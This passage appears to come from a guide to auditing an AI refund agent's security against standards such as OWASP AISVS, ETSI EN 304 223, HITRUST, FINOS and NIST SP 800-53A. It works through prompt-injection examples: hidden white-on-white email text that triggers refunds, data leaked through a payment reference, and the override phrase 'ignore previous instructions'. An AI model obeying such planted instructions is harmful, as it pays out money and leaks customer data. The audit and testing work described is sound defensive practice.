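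Some requirements call for a measurement but leave the threshold open. One appears in the March draft of the chapter on resistance to attack, which survives in a Japanese translation, *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*. It covers filters that look for suspicious inputs. The organisation has to tune the filter on representative sets of clean and hostile inputs, then measure and document its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags.

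Suppose the retailer runs such a filter on 1,000 genuine customer emails. Holding back 40 of them gives a false-positive rate of 4%. The rate would be 40% if the filter held back 400, and customers would be angry, but the retailer would still have measured and documented it. Two auditors given the same emails would calculate the same rate, though they could disagree about whether the emails were representative. The requirement doesn't set an acceptable rate. It also doesn't require a figure for missed attacks, even though a filter can reach a false-positive rate of zero by holding nothing back.

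The general form is m(s) ≤ θ, where m(s) is the measured value for system s and θ is the highest acceptable value. If the audited organisation chooses θ after seeing m(s), it can always set θ high enough for any system to pass. If it has to write θ down beforehand and keep to it, the requirement has some force because the organisation can miss its own target, although it can still choose an easy one.

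**Claims about all future behaviour.** OWASP's April draft also required checks after each action to detect unintended side effects. This requirement has the form ∀x D(x), meaning that the checks detect every unintended side effect x. As with injection, tests can show that a system fails the requirement but not that it meets it. In Threat B, a customer's address leaks through the payment reference. A check that compares only the amount and the recipient's account with the claim would miss the leak. An auditor who tests only wrong amounts might therefore report a pass, while one who thinks of the reference field might report a failure.

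The retailer can make the claim testable by narrowing it, as OWASP did with operating-system calls in ASVS. The requirement could be that a check compares every field of the bank transfer with an approved value before the payment is sent. The auditor could then check each field. Some claims about all future behaviour are also decidable, because they follow from how the software is built. One requirement in the draft was that application code or a policy engine makes every access decision, and that nothing the model writes can override it. An auditor with the source code can look for the places where the refund service checks permissions. If none of them uses the model's text as proof of permission, the requirement also holds for future emails.

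Requirements often mix these kinds in one sentence. If auditors split a mixed requirement into its parts before they start, they will at least know which part they disagree about.

### A credential schedule of ten years

Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 leaves its threshold open. An agent's credentials must "rotate on a defined schedule", but OWASP gives no maximum interval.

Suppose the retailer puts the refund agent into service in October 2026 and writes in its operations manual that staff will replace the agent's key every ten years, starting in October 2036. An auditor who applies the requirement literally in 2027 has no grounds for a finding, because the schedule is defined and nobody has missed a date. A stricter auditor might object that "rotate" implies a replacement has already happened. On that reading, a company with a 90-day schedule would also fail during its first 90 days, and the retailer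 would pass in 2036 without having improved anything.

The requirement does exclude companies that have no schedule or ignore the one they have. For a buyer worried about stolen keys, though, the time between replacements matters most. If a thief copies the key at a random moment, nobody notices, and the key stops working when the retailer replaces it, the thief can use it for half that time on average. That is five years with a ten-year schedule and 45 days with a 90-day schedule.

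Ninety days is a common choice. The identity-management company Okta, in Okta's *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* (2026), recommends storing agent credentials in a central vault and rotating them automatically, "e.g., every 90 days". Okta sells products for managing such credentials, and the checklist offers no evidence that 90 days is better than 30. It is certainly better than ten years. A rewritten requirement could use it like this:

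"Verify that every credential the agent uses to identify itself to other software expires within 90 days of issue, and that the other software rejects it after it expires."

The table applies both wordings to five invented cases.

| What the auditor finds | Released C9.4.3 | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day schedule, all replacements on time, old keys rejected | Met | Met |
| Ten-year schedule, key now one year old and still valid | Met | Not met |
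| 90-day schedule, but the key in use is 140 days old | Not met | Not met |
| 30-day schedule, all replacements on time, but the refund service still accepts last year's keys | Met, if "rotate" only means issuing a new key | Not met |
| No written schedule, but every key expires after an hour and stops working | Auditors could disagree | Met |

Loose wording can also count against a careful company, as in the last case. Keys that last an hour are much safer than keys that last 90 days, but an auditor who insists on a written schedule might record an exception. The rewritten requirement concerns the keys themselves, so the auditor can test it by reading expiry dates and trying an expired key.

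Even the rewritten requirement leaves the retailer exposed. A thief who takes one 95-euro refund an hour for 45 days collects 102,600 euros. The retailer most needs a way to cancel the key as soon as someone notices the theft. OWASP's April draft required credentials to rotate on signs of compromise as well as on a schedule, with rapid revocation. The released C9.4.3 keeps only the schedule. This makes it easier to audit, since two auditors could disagree about what counts as rapid, but the revocation requirement would have done more to limit the theft. A specific time limit would have kept it testable. For example, an auditor could use a timed drill to check the requirement "Verify that staff can make any agent credential unusable within one hour of a report of theft."

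### Provisions of differing force in EN 304 223

The European standards body ETSI groups the provisions of its AI security standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), under 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. An organisation that does not follow a recommendation can still conform to the standard.

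A provision's verb shows how binding it is, but not how well an auditor can test it. The table compares some provisions from the standard.

| Provision | Verb | What it covers | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Shall | Developers release cryptographic hashes for model components that others receive | Computing the hash of a component and comparing |
| 5.2.5-1 | Shall | Released systems have gone through testing as part of a security assessment | Records of the tests |
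| 5.2.5-2.1 | Should | Developers and operators use independent security testers with relevant skills | Contracts and the testers' qualifications |
| 5.1.2-2 | Shall | Design and implementation withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Nothing finite, if read literally |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. Two auditors who check a component's hash will get the same answer, but a match proves only that the component is the one the developer released, which could itself be a poisoned model.

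Provision 5.1.2-2 has the strongest verb but is the hardest to test. Developers and operators shall ensure that the design and implementation of an AI system "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". One auditor might read this as a duty to design with attacks in mind, and accept a design document that discusses them. Another might read it as a property of the finished system, and fail the refund agent if a single hidden instruction works. ETSI notes in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, which favours the first reading. To apply 5.1.2-2 consistently, an auditor would need guidance such as ETSI's companion document on assessing conformance, TS 104 216.

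The choice between "shall" and "should" can also leave a gap between two provisions. System operators "shall" log system and user actions, but they "should" analyse those logs for anomalies and security breaches. A retailer that logs every action of its refund agent but never reads the logs still meets the only mandatory provision in the principle on monitoring. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat security testing. In the principle on testing, four of the six provisions are recommendations.

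Unlike AISVS, EN 304 223 names the party responsible for a requirement. By its definitions, a retailer that adapts a model and runs the resulting agent is both a developer and a system operator. That helps when it is unclear whether the retailer or its model supplier is responsible for something. Another provision fits the 100-euro rule well. Where human oversight is a control, the standard requires the developer or operator to design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to reduce the risk through that oversight. A sentence about approvals in the model's instructions would be hard to defend as a verified technical measure.

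### HITRUST's evaluative elements

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies against its own security framework, divides a requirement into numbered parts called evaluative elements. Its requirement on security assessments of AI systems has four. A company seeking certification must perform assessments, for example by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It must do so (1) before deploying a new model, (2) before deploying new or significantly changed infrastructure, and (3) at least once a year. It must then (4) take whatever measures it considers necessary based on the results.

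Numbering the elements lets an assessor judge each part of a mixed requirement separately. If the retailer tested its first model and repeated the test a year later, but moved to another cloud provider without testing, the assessor can record a failure on element 2 and discuss the others separately. Two assessors who disagree can see which element they disagree about. The assessor also checks each element in several ways. For "policy" and "procedure", the assessor looks for rules and for steps to carry them out. For "implemented", the assessor samples actual security reports. For "measured", the assessor checks whether the organisation tracks how well the element is working, and for "managed", how it treats the problems it finds. HITRUST accepts undocumented policies and procedures, subject to its scoring rules, so an organisation without the right paperwork doesn't automatically fail.

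None of the four elements sets a result that the system has to reach. Suppose a red team sends the refund agent 100 emails with hidden instructions, and the agent pays out on 30 of them. The retailer reads the report, decides that losses of 95 euros are tolerable and changes nothing. An assessor can still truthfully conclude that the retailer met the rule, because the tests took place on time and the rule requires only the measures that the retailer deems necessary. This conclusion proves that red teaming happened, but it isn't evidence that the agent resists hidden instructions.

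The red team might not have tried hidden instructions. The assessments must "include consideration of AI-specific security threats", and the examples given are poisoning and model inversion, which infers facts about the training data from a model's outputs. HITRUST lists OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection among the sources that discuss the rule, so a good assessor would probably ask about it, though the rule doesn't require that.

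A second rule also leaves room for inaction. HITRUST requires organisations that produce certain machine learning models to evaluate whether they need extra measures against poisoning and against evasion, an attack through misleading inputs. They must document the evaluation, repeat it at least every six months, revisit it after incidents and implement the measures they deem necessary. An organisation that deems no measures necessary automatically meets the last requirement. The rule applies only to non-generative models, so it doesn't cover the refund agent. But a company with a fraud-detection model could comply by writing two short memos a year to record that it needs no further measures, unless the assessor challenges its reasoning.

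HITRUST does set some numeric limits, such as "at least annually" and "at least semiannually", which a company can't satisfy with a ten-year plan. C9.4.3 has no such limits. The HITRUST limits specify how often something must happen, but not what result it must produce.

### Documentation and fixed numbers

Critics complain that such standards reward organisations for producing documents. The ten-year schedule and the red-team report that changes nothing both support the complaint. Beard makes a similar complaint about governance work, writing that "governance documentation alone does not prove that AI controls work", and presents AISVS as the remedy. LRQA sells assurance services, so it benefits if companies agree. His point about governance is sound, but C9.4.3 shows that a technical standard can have the same weakness, since the retailer's only evidence of rotation for the first ten years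 would be one line in a manual.

How much this matters depends on what the organisation uses the standard for. *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026), from the security consultancy Blueinfy, describes sending AISVS questionnaires to development teams before or during construction. One sample question asks whether an AI agent can invoke privileged tools without sufficient authorisation. At that stage there is little to examine except documents and intentions, but the question is still useful if it makes the retailer's developers realise that the agent can pay strangers. Blueinfy reports fewer redesigns and less repair work as a result, although it gives no figures and sells this kind of service. The completed questionnaire becomes a problem if someone later presents it as audit evidence. The answer "Yes, the refund service checks authorisation" described a plan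 when the developer wrote it, and nobody has yet verified whether the finished service does so.

Defenders of open wording reply that fixed numbers would soon be obsolete. This seems right for numbers that measure the results of attacks. Suppose OWASP had required an agent to obey no more than 5% of a fixed set of 500 hostile emails. Suppliers could train their models on those emails, attackers would write different ones, and within a year a buyer might learn very little from a pass. ATLAS is growing so fast that any fixed set of attacks would quickly fall behind. The right limit also depends on what the agent can do. A 5% limit might be acceptable for an agent that sorts complaints but far too high for one that sends money.

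The reply is much weaker for a key's maximum lifetime. A thief can misuse a stolen key for as long as it works, whichever model the agent runs on, so a 90-day limit would still be useful after a new model came out. Testing intervals are somewhere in between. Beard reports LRQA's warning that annual or infrequent validation is under pressure because AI systems change continuously. That suggests HITRUST's yearly minimum may already be too infrequent for some systems, though its separate rule about new models covers part of the gap. Even so, a somewhat outdated fixed interval excludes more bad practice than letting the audited company choose its own interval, which could be ten years.

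Standards bodies can also revise numbers. OWASP allows material edits to requirements in minor versions, so it could tighten a limit in version 1.01 without reorganising the chapters. Someone would have to choose and defend each figure, and an arbitrary threshold, like those in the Eticas severity scale, can look more scientific than it is. For an interval, a slightly wrong choice has modest consequences. In the earlier calculation, the average theft would last 30 days with a 60-day interval and 45 days with a 90-day interval.

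A buyer can write the missing number into a contract without waiting for OWASP, for example "v1.0-C9.4.3, with a maximum interval of 90 days". OWASP already suggests citing individual requirements when evaluating vendors. Without such a contract, the auditor can ask the retailer to commit to its numbers before anyone collects evidence, then print them beside the verdicts. A retailer that chose and met an interval of ten years would still pass, but few buyers who saw that number would mistake it for good practice.

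## Choosing a standard and mapping threats to its requirements

At least seven published documents could supply the requirements for an audit of the refund agent. Some are used to assess the system, others a product, and others the organisation behind it.

Earlier sections covered AISVS, EN 304 223, HITRUST's certification and ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance. NIST's control overlays adapt SP 800-53 to AI systems. SP 800-53 is the general catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use.

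### What each standard judges

| Standard | Object judged | Evidence expected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS | An AI system and its components | Code, configuration and test results for each requirement | Version 1.0 stable, 1.01 in development |
| EN 304 223 | An AI model or system throughout its life, and the duties of those who build and run it | Test records, file hashes, logs, design documents | European Standard |
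| HITRUST AI security certification | A deployed AI system within the organisation's security programme | Policies, procedures and samples of records showing that staff follow them | Certification available |
| AI Controls Matrix | An organisation in a particular role, such as application provider | Audit plans, policies, contracts, records of controls | Version 1.1, June 2026 |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent as a product, and the vendor's practices around it | Documents and results of adversarial tests | Certification available |
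| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits, management reviews | Published December 2023, certification available |
| NIST control overlays | A system and the environment it runs in | Documents, interviews and tests | Announced as a series in August 2025; a buyer should check which overlays are final |

The AI Controls Matrix is the hardest to place, because its controls depend on the organisation's role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* tell companies to hire independent assessors with AI expertise and to include adversarial testing "where applicable". The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tell auditors to inspect the company's audit charter to see whether its scope explicitly includes AI, which is evidence about how the company audits itself.

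AISVS suits a developer best because its requirements concern things a developer can change. If the refund service accepts an expired key, for example, a developer can fix the code that week. OWASP suggests building the requirements into code reviews and automated release checks.

A buyer usually can't see the supplier's code and may have twenty suppliers to compare, so relying on an outside body's certificate is more practical than checking 191 requirements. For an agent that takes actions, AIUC-1 is probably the closest fit. HITRUST makes sense for buyers who already ask suppliers for its other certifications, as many do in US healthcare. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a reasonable extra, but a company can hold one without anyone having tested its agent by attacking it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* have the auditor confirm that the buyer's contracts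 state its audit requirements for vendors. Without such a clause, a buyer may have no right to see the evidence.

European regulators have good reasons to prefer EN 304 223. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) explains that the text became a European Standard after consultation with national standards bodies from more than 30 countries, and that it covers five stages from design to end of life. It also names who has to do what, which a regulator needs to hold anyone responsible. ETSI has mapped the standard to the EU's AI Act and presents it as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions. But ETSI also says that a committee of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is developing the standards that will underpin the Act, so a regulator should not accept conformity with EN 304 223 as proof of conformity with the Act. A US federal agency would more naturally turn to NIST's overlays, since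 its staff already work with SP 800-53.

The retailer buys the model and builds everything around it. All three threats in its scoping table pass through software it built, so the audit uses AISVS at Level 2.

### One chain from threat to requirement

A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one framework to entries in another. An auditor can use it to get from a label such as LLM01 to something they can check. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a catalogue of cloud controls with a part on generative AI, and a reader can follow a complete chain of these links through it.

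1. The threat. FINOS's *Prompt Injection* entry has the identifier CCC.GenAI.TH01 and covers direct and indirect injection. It links to LLM01:2025 in the OWASP list and to AML.T0051 in ATLAS, including the sub-technique for indirect injection.
2. The control. FINOS lists three controls against this threat: filtering what goes into the model, filtering what comes out, and a programme of quality control and red teaming.
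3. The assessment requirement. FINOS's *Model Input Filtering and Sanitisation* page breaks the first control into two requirements. AR01 is that untrusted input "MUST be validated before it is passed to a GenAI model". Under AR02, the organisation must block or clean any input in which validation detects a malicious pattern.

The retailer's auditor can apply both to the email with white-on-white text. For AR01, the auditor confirms that every email goes through a filter before it reaches the model. FINOS doesn't specify what "validated" involves, so a filter that looks only for the words "ignore previous instructions" might pass.

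AR02 has the form D(x) → B(x), meaning that if the filter detects something malicious in input x, the system blocks or cleans x. If the filter overlooks the white text, D(x) is false, so the statement is true and the agent meets AR02 even though it pays out 95 euros. A filter that never detected anything would never breach AR02. Of the three controls, only red teaming is likely to reveal that the filter is useless.

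None of the three controls limits what the agent may do after an attacker has fooled it. An auditor who followed only these links might never look at the 100-euro rule, although it is the retailer's best protection against a large loss. The auditor has to start from excessive agency as well as prompt injection to find that rule.

Links also become unreliable when someone follows several in a row. FINOS links prompt injection to the ATLAS technique for jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules. Suppose a vendor tests its chatbot for jailbreaks, then follows the link from jailbreaks to FINOS's prompt injection entry, and from there to LLM01:2025. The vendor could then record that it has tested for prompt injection, even though nobody has sent the chatbot an email with hidden text. A link means only that two entries have something in common, and what they have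 in common can differ at each step. FINOS has a column for the strength of each link, which could help, but the value is 0 for all ten of prompt injection's outside links, presumably because nobody has rated them.

### RAND's tables and OWASP's crosswalk

RAND, a US research organisation, works in the opposite direction. Its tables start with a control and list the threats it mitigates, taken from OWASP's lists and from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Each row also explains in a sentence why the control is relevant. This explanation is the most useful part, because a reader can disagree with a reason much more easily than with a bare identifier.

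For example, RAND lists prompt injection as mitigated by a control that calls for a clear way to report harmful outputs and a bounty for jailbreaks. The stated reason is that fast reporting leads to fast repair. This control would help the retailer after the first theft but would not stop it. RAND uses "mitigated" for measures that prevent, detect or report attacks, so an auditor has to read the stated reasons to tell them apart.

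A heading this broad can be matched to many threats. RAND's table for AI in internal products has 23 controls. One of them, regular monitoring and auditing of how people and programs use the model, is listed beside 19 threats, including six of the ten entries in the OWASP LLM list. Another, documenting and reviewing changes to data, code and configuration, is listed beside three more of the ten. A company that had set up some logging and a change register could therefore claim to have controls against every entry except overreliance on the model's output.

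RAND uses the numbering from an early edition of the LLM list without giving the year, and its LLM06 is a different risk from the LLM06 of 2025 or 2026. FINOS avoids this problem by including the year, as in LLM01:2025. A careful crosswalk gives the versions of both documents for every link.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is far larger than either. It connects 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An earlier description from April 2026, *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, gives 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, so the number of vulnerability-framework pairs has grown from 820 to 1,275. At ten minutes a pair, one person would need about 212 hours to review them all, and would have to recheck some whenever a framework changed. The crosswalk is a quick way to find out which ISO or NIST control a customer is likely to ask about, but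 an auditor should read both the vulnerability and the control before relying on a link between them.

The April description also offered to "score your coverage in 60 seconds". Users selected the frameworks they implemented, and a web page displayed the gaps. They could then upload results from testing tools to validate the score. Without that upload, the score depended entirely on which frameworks the user selected.

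### Mapping the refund agent's threats to AISVS

The table maps the three threats from the scoping record to chapters and topics in AISVS 1.0. For the agent and MCP chapters, the topics come from Beard's description of the released chapters, and for the other chapters, the table uses the chapter titles.

| Threat | AISVS chapters and topics | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A: hidden text triggers a 95-euro refund | 2, input validation; 9, human approval for high-impact actions | The filter misses the text, and 95 euros is too little to need approval |
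| B: another customer's address appears in the payment reference | 5, access control; 7, output control; 10, authorisation for each tool and schema validation | An address is valid text, so it passes a check on format |
| C: a customer splits a 190-euro claim | No close match; 9, execution budgets, is the nearest | Each email starts a new count |

Beard reports that the MCP chapter covers screening tool responses for indirect prompt injection before they reach the model. This screening would not stop threat A, because the refund agent uses MCP only for the customer records and the refund service, while the emails come straight from the retailer's mail software. An auditor who mapped requirements by title would wrongly mark threat A as covered. The requirement does apply to a variation of the attack, in which a customer types instructions into the delivery notes on their own account and waits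 for the agent to look up the record. The auditor should add that path to the drawing of the system.

For threat B, schema validation checks whether a tool call has the right fields and types. A bank transfer's reference field might allow 140 characters of text, so most addresses would pass. Access control does more if it lets the agent read only the record of the customer who wrote the email. The simplest remedy is to have the refund service, instead of the agent, fill in the reference with the order number. The auditor can then confirm from the code that no text from the model reaches that field.

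AISVS, which leaves ordinary application security to ASVS, has no requirement that fits Threat C well. Its execution budgets limit what an agent may use up, but in *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a draft from April 2026, the spending counters only add up within one request chain, meaning all the steps that follow from a single request. Two emails would start two chains of 95 euros each, and unless OWASP changed this before the release, the budget would not count them together. The auditor could write a separate requirement: "Verify that the refund service adds up all refunds for the same order and refuses any that would bring the total above 100 euros without a recorded human approval." If the service pays two test claims of 95 euros for the same order without that approval, it fails the requirement.

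The auditor should enter this as "no AISVS requirement; auditor's own". If the auditor wrote "chapter 9" instead, a reader would assume that a pass on chapter 9 covered split claims.

### Three figures for coverage

People often summarise a mapping as a percentage. The retailer's scoping record lists ten applicable threats: the seven LLM entries that the auditor will test, split claims, and two supplier risks (supply chain and poisoning). Suppose the audit turns out as follows.

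| What the auditor counts | Threats | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Threats with a mapped requirement | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Threats with an implemented control | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Threats with a control shown to work | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The auditor can work out the first figure without seeing the agent. All ten threats have a requirement, counting the one the auditor wrote for split claims. The second figure is lower because the retailer hasn't yet built anything to add up refunds. The auditor also has no access to the model's supplier, so can't confirm any controls there, though the supplier may well have good ones.

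The third figure requires testing the controls. Suppose the refund service refused 101 euros without approval and rejected malformed amounts, a flood of test emails hit the processing limit, and attempts to extract the agent's hidden instructions revealed nothing an attacker could use. Those four results bring the third figure to 40%. Nobody has tested the retailer's email filter, its check for personal data in outgoing text or its rule for verifying lost parcels. The filter is the main defence against threat A, so prompt injection counts towards the 70% but not the 40%.

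All three figures are correct, but a supplier that wanted to impress would quote the first. It could also raise a figure by leaving uncovered threats out of the total. If the retailer excluded the two supplier risks because the auditor could not examine them, the third figure would rise from 40% to 50% with no change to the agent. Percentages also count every threat equally, although a flood of emails and a series of fraudulent refunds would cost the retailer very different amounts. A buyer who receives a coverage figure should ask which threats were counted and how the supplier decided that a threat was covered.

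### Turning ATLAS mitigations into executable rules

A crosswalk leaves the auditor to decide how well the linked controls protect against an attack. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) replaces part of that judgement with rules a program can run. The assessor inspects files such as dependency lists, build settings, scan reports and security policies, and uses them to score each control from 0 to 3. For vulnerability scanning, a project scores 0 if it never scans, 1 if it scans occasionally, 2 if it scans on a schedule, and 3 if it also blocks code changes that fail the scan.

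The program then calculates the strength of each ATLAS mitigation from the controls linked to it. Some controls are mandatory, so the weakest one counts. Others can substitute for one another, so the strongest one counts:

strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute)

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the substitutes score 0 and 2, the strength is min(1, 2) = 1.

For each attack technique, the researchers divide the mitigations into core ones, which block the attack directly, and optional ones. The program gives the technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the controls do least to prevent it. The paper sets this out as four logical conditions, which amount to one formula:

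feasibility = max(3 − weakest core mitigation, 2 − weakest optional mitigation, 0)

A technique is therefore at level 3 if even one core mitigation is missing, whatever else the project has done. Huang and colleagues stress that the level is not a probability of attack.

They tried the method on five open-source projects: three that run AI models as services (KServe, vLLM and TorchServe), the computer-vision library Ultralytics, and a small demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. Their full list has 62 controls, but they scored only the 15 that leave evidence in a public code repository. An applicable control got a 0 if the files showed no sign of it. These scores let them assess 54 techniques from version 5.1.1 of ATLAS. They gave every technique the same impact, 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, because they could not know how anyone deploys the software.

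They then hypothetically raised eight of the 15 controls to 3 wherever those controls applied, and ran the rules again. The index in the table is the sum of feasibility times impact over all 54 techniques, so its maximum is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at level 3, before and after | Techniques at level 0, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19, 19 | 2, 9 |
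| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25, 25 | 0, 9 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30, 25 | 0, 9 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42, 38 | 0, 9 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54, 43 | 0, 9 |

The index fell for every project, but under the rules a higher control score can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The size of the fall depends on how the researchers linked controls to mitigations. When they made every linked control mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after. The number of techniques left at level 3 is more informative. Even with eight controls at full strength, each project had at least 19 such techniques, because core mitigations were missing elsewhere.

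The researchers also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automated inventory of software components and a code scan. In each copy, one of 54 techniques moved from level 1 to level 0. The result is small, but it is based on files that others can check.

The formal verification covers the step from scores to levels. Software called an SMT solver searched for counterexamples to four properties:

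- Every result stays between 0 and 3.
- Every possible set of scores produces a level for every technique.
- The program reports the highest level whose condition holds.
- Raising a control's score never raises a technique's feasibility.

The search took 302 queries and found no counterexample. Fifteen controls with four levels each allow 4¹⁵ combinations, about a billion, so ordinary testing could have covered only a small fraction. An auditor who uses the program can be confident that the same scores and policy settings will give the same levels, and that better controls won't produce a worse grade.

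The proof covers the formula, not the links between controls and mitigations. If someone linked the ATLAS mitigation for guardrails on generative AI to a single control, having an address for reporting vulnerabilities, the formula would still have all four properties. It also has them under the strict mapping, which gave all five projects the same result.

The proof also doesn't cover the scores that the assessor enters. A second assessor rescored two of the projects and agreed exactly with the first on 18 of 30 scores. Eleven of the others differed by one level and one by two. In seven of these 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave a 0, and a single 0 can be enough to put a technique at level 3. The disagreements could therefore matter, although Huang and colleagues argue that such small differences are unlikely to change the results much. Running the rules on the second assessor's scores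 would show how much they matter. Some disagreements arose because a project described a practice in its documentation but had no file that enforced it. The researchers kept the lower score in ambiguous cases, which is sensible, but the accepted evidence for access control still consists of documentation and security policies.

The study did not include any attacks on the five projects, so its scores are closest to the second coverage figure, for implemented controls, and can't be used for the third. Its full list includes a control for filtering injected prompts, but that control is not among the 15 the researchers scored, so a project with no defence against white-on-white text could get the same results.

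## Collecting evidence and checking it

The auditor of the refund agent now has to check the requirement that the refund service refuse any refund above 100 euros that lacks a recorded human approval. The auditor can read the policy and the code, question the people who approve refunds, or attempt a refund above the limit without approval. NIST calls these methods examine, interview and test in SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing the controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue. The current edition is NIST (2022), patched in November 2023.

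### Examine, interview and test

The 2014 edition of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* defines three methods for assessing a control. Examining includes reading documents, inspecting software and watching people work. Interviewing means discussing the control with individuals or groups, partly to learn where to find better evidence. Testing means running something under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

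Each method has two settings. Depth is how closely the assessor looks, and coverage is how many items are assessed and which ones. Both can be basic, focused or comprehensive, and each level includes everything in the level below. Basic work can show that a control is in place and free of obvious errors. Focused work gives more reason to believe that the control is correct and operates as intended. Comprehensive work also gives more reason to believe that it does so consistently over time.

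NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which accompanies worked examples for older editions, gives each depth its own verb. An assessor "reviews" a document at the basic level, "studies" it at the focused level and "analyzes" it at the comprehensive level. In ordinary English these are nearly synonyms, so a reader learns little from "we studied the refund policy". The auditor should write down the actions instead. For the approval rule they might be these:

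| Method | Basic | Focused adds | Comprehensive adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Read the refund policy and look at the approval screen | Read the code that checks for an approval | Trace every route in the code by which money can leave |
| Interview | Ask the head of customer service how approvals work | Ask approvers what they look at before they approve | Ask every approver about outages, busy days and workarounds |
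| Test | Attempt a refund of 101 euros without approval | Try an approval that belongs to another order, or one from the agent's own account | Use knowledge of the code to try every route, including with the approval system switched off |

Whether a test finds a flaw can depend on its details. If the code compares the refund amount with 100 and ignores the currency, a refund of 95 pounds goes through even though it is worth more than 100 euros. The basic test would miss this, but an auditor who read the code first would probably think to try a refund in pounds.

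Basic coverage uses a representative sample. Focused coverage adds specific items that matter most, and comprehensive coverage uses a "sufficiently large" sample. NIST leaves the sample size to the organisation, in discussion with the assessors. Auditors could therefore check 25 refunds in one audit and 4,000 in another, and both audits could have comprehensive coverage.

Suppose the auditor applies all three methods. The policy requires approval, the code checks for it, and the refund service refuses the 101-euro refund. Then one of the approvers mentions that the approval system broke down one afternoon in March, and that an administrator switched off the check so that customers wouldn't have to wait. This doesn't prove that an unapproved refund went out, but the auditor now knows which records to look at, and couldn't have learned that from the policy or the test.

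NIST's worked examples list "precursor" controls, which an assessor should check first because later conclusions depend on them. For the approval rule, the precursor is the control that limits who can write approval records. If the agent's own account can create them, a fooled agent could approve its own refunds, and even a complete set of records would not prove that a human had approved them.

Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, apply the same methods to companies that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. They break each requirement into determination statements, each of which the assessor has to find satisfied or "other than satisfied". Where a requirement leaves a value open, the first statement is that the organisation has defined the value. For the refund rule, the statements could be:

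- The retailer has defined the amount above which a human must approve a refund.
- The retailer has defined who may approve.
- The refund service refuses any refund above that amount unless one of those people has approved it.

An unsuitable value would satisfy a statement of the first type, as with the ten-year key schedule, but the auditor at least has to find out the value.

Ross and Pillitteri also list documents, people and mechanisms that the assessor can choose from for each requirement. They don't expect the assessor to use a particular number of methods. That flexibility is reasonable, because reading the code may settle one requirement while another needs all three methods. It also means that a reader can't infer from "assessed using NIST's procedures" that the assessor ran any tests.

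### Which evidence to trust

A manager's statement that every large refund had approval may be false, either because the manager is lying to pass an audit or because the manager is mistaken. The table ranks six kinds of evidence for the approval rule from weakest to strongest, by how hard they are to fake or get wrong.

| Evidence | How it could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|
| A manager's statement | The manager may be describing how approvals ought to work |
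| A written policy | Staff may not follow it, or may never have read it |
| A screenshot of the approval setting | It shows one screen at one moment, possibly in a test environment, and anyone can edit an image |
| A log exported by the retailer | An employee chose the dates and filters, and could have changed the file |
| A query the auditor runs on the records | The records may be incomplete, or a field may not mean what its name suggests |
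| A test the auditor repeats | It covers only the conditions the auditor tried, on the day of the test |

The order isn't a ranking of usefulness. A repeated test is the best evidence that the refund service refuses 101 euros today, but the auditor can't test how the service behaved last March, so the query is better evidence for that afternoon. An admission is also stronger evidence than a reassurance from the same person. For example, the approver who mentioned the outage had little reason to invent it.

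An auditor can often get more reliable evidence with little extra effort. Instead of accepting a log by email, the auditor can sit beside the employee who exports it, read the filter and note the number of rows. Comparing the total with the retailer's bank statements is better still, because the bank produces them independently. A policy, a screenshot and a statement from the same manager corroborate each other much less than evidence from independent sources, since one misunderstanding could explain all three.

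### What to record about an AI system

The agent's behaviour depends on several things besides the refund service's code, and these may change separately. An auditor who sends the agent an email with hidden text and reports "no refund issued" therefore has to record what the agent consisted of during the test.

| Record | Example of a change that could make the result out of date |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the same product name |
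| System prompt, the retailer's standing instructions to the model | An employee adds "be generous with late parcels" |
| Tools | The agent gains a tool for issuing vouchers |
| Permissions | The agent can now read every customer's record instead of the sender's only |
| Retrieval data, the documents and records the agent looks up | A delivery note written by a customer now contains instructions |
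| Guardrail settings, such as the filter on incoming email | An employee loosens the filter after customers complain |

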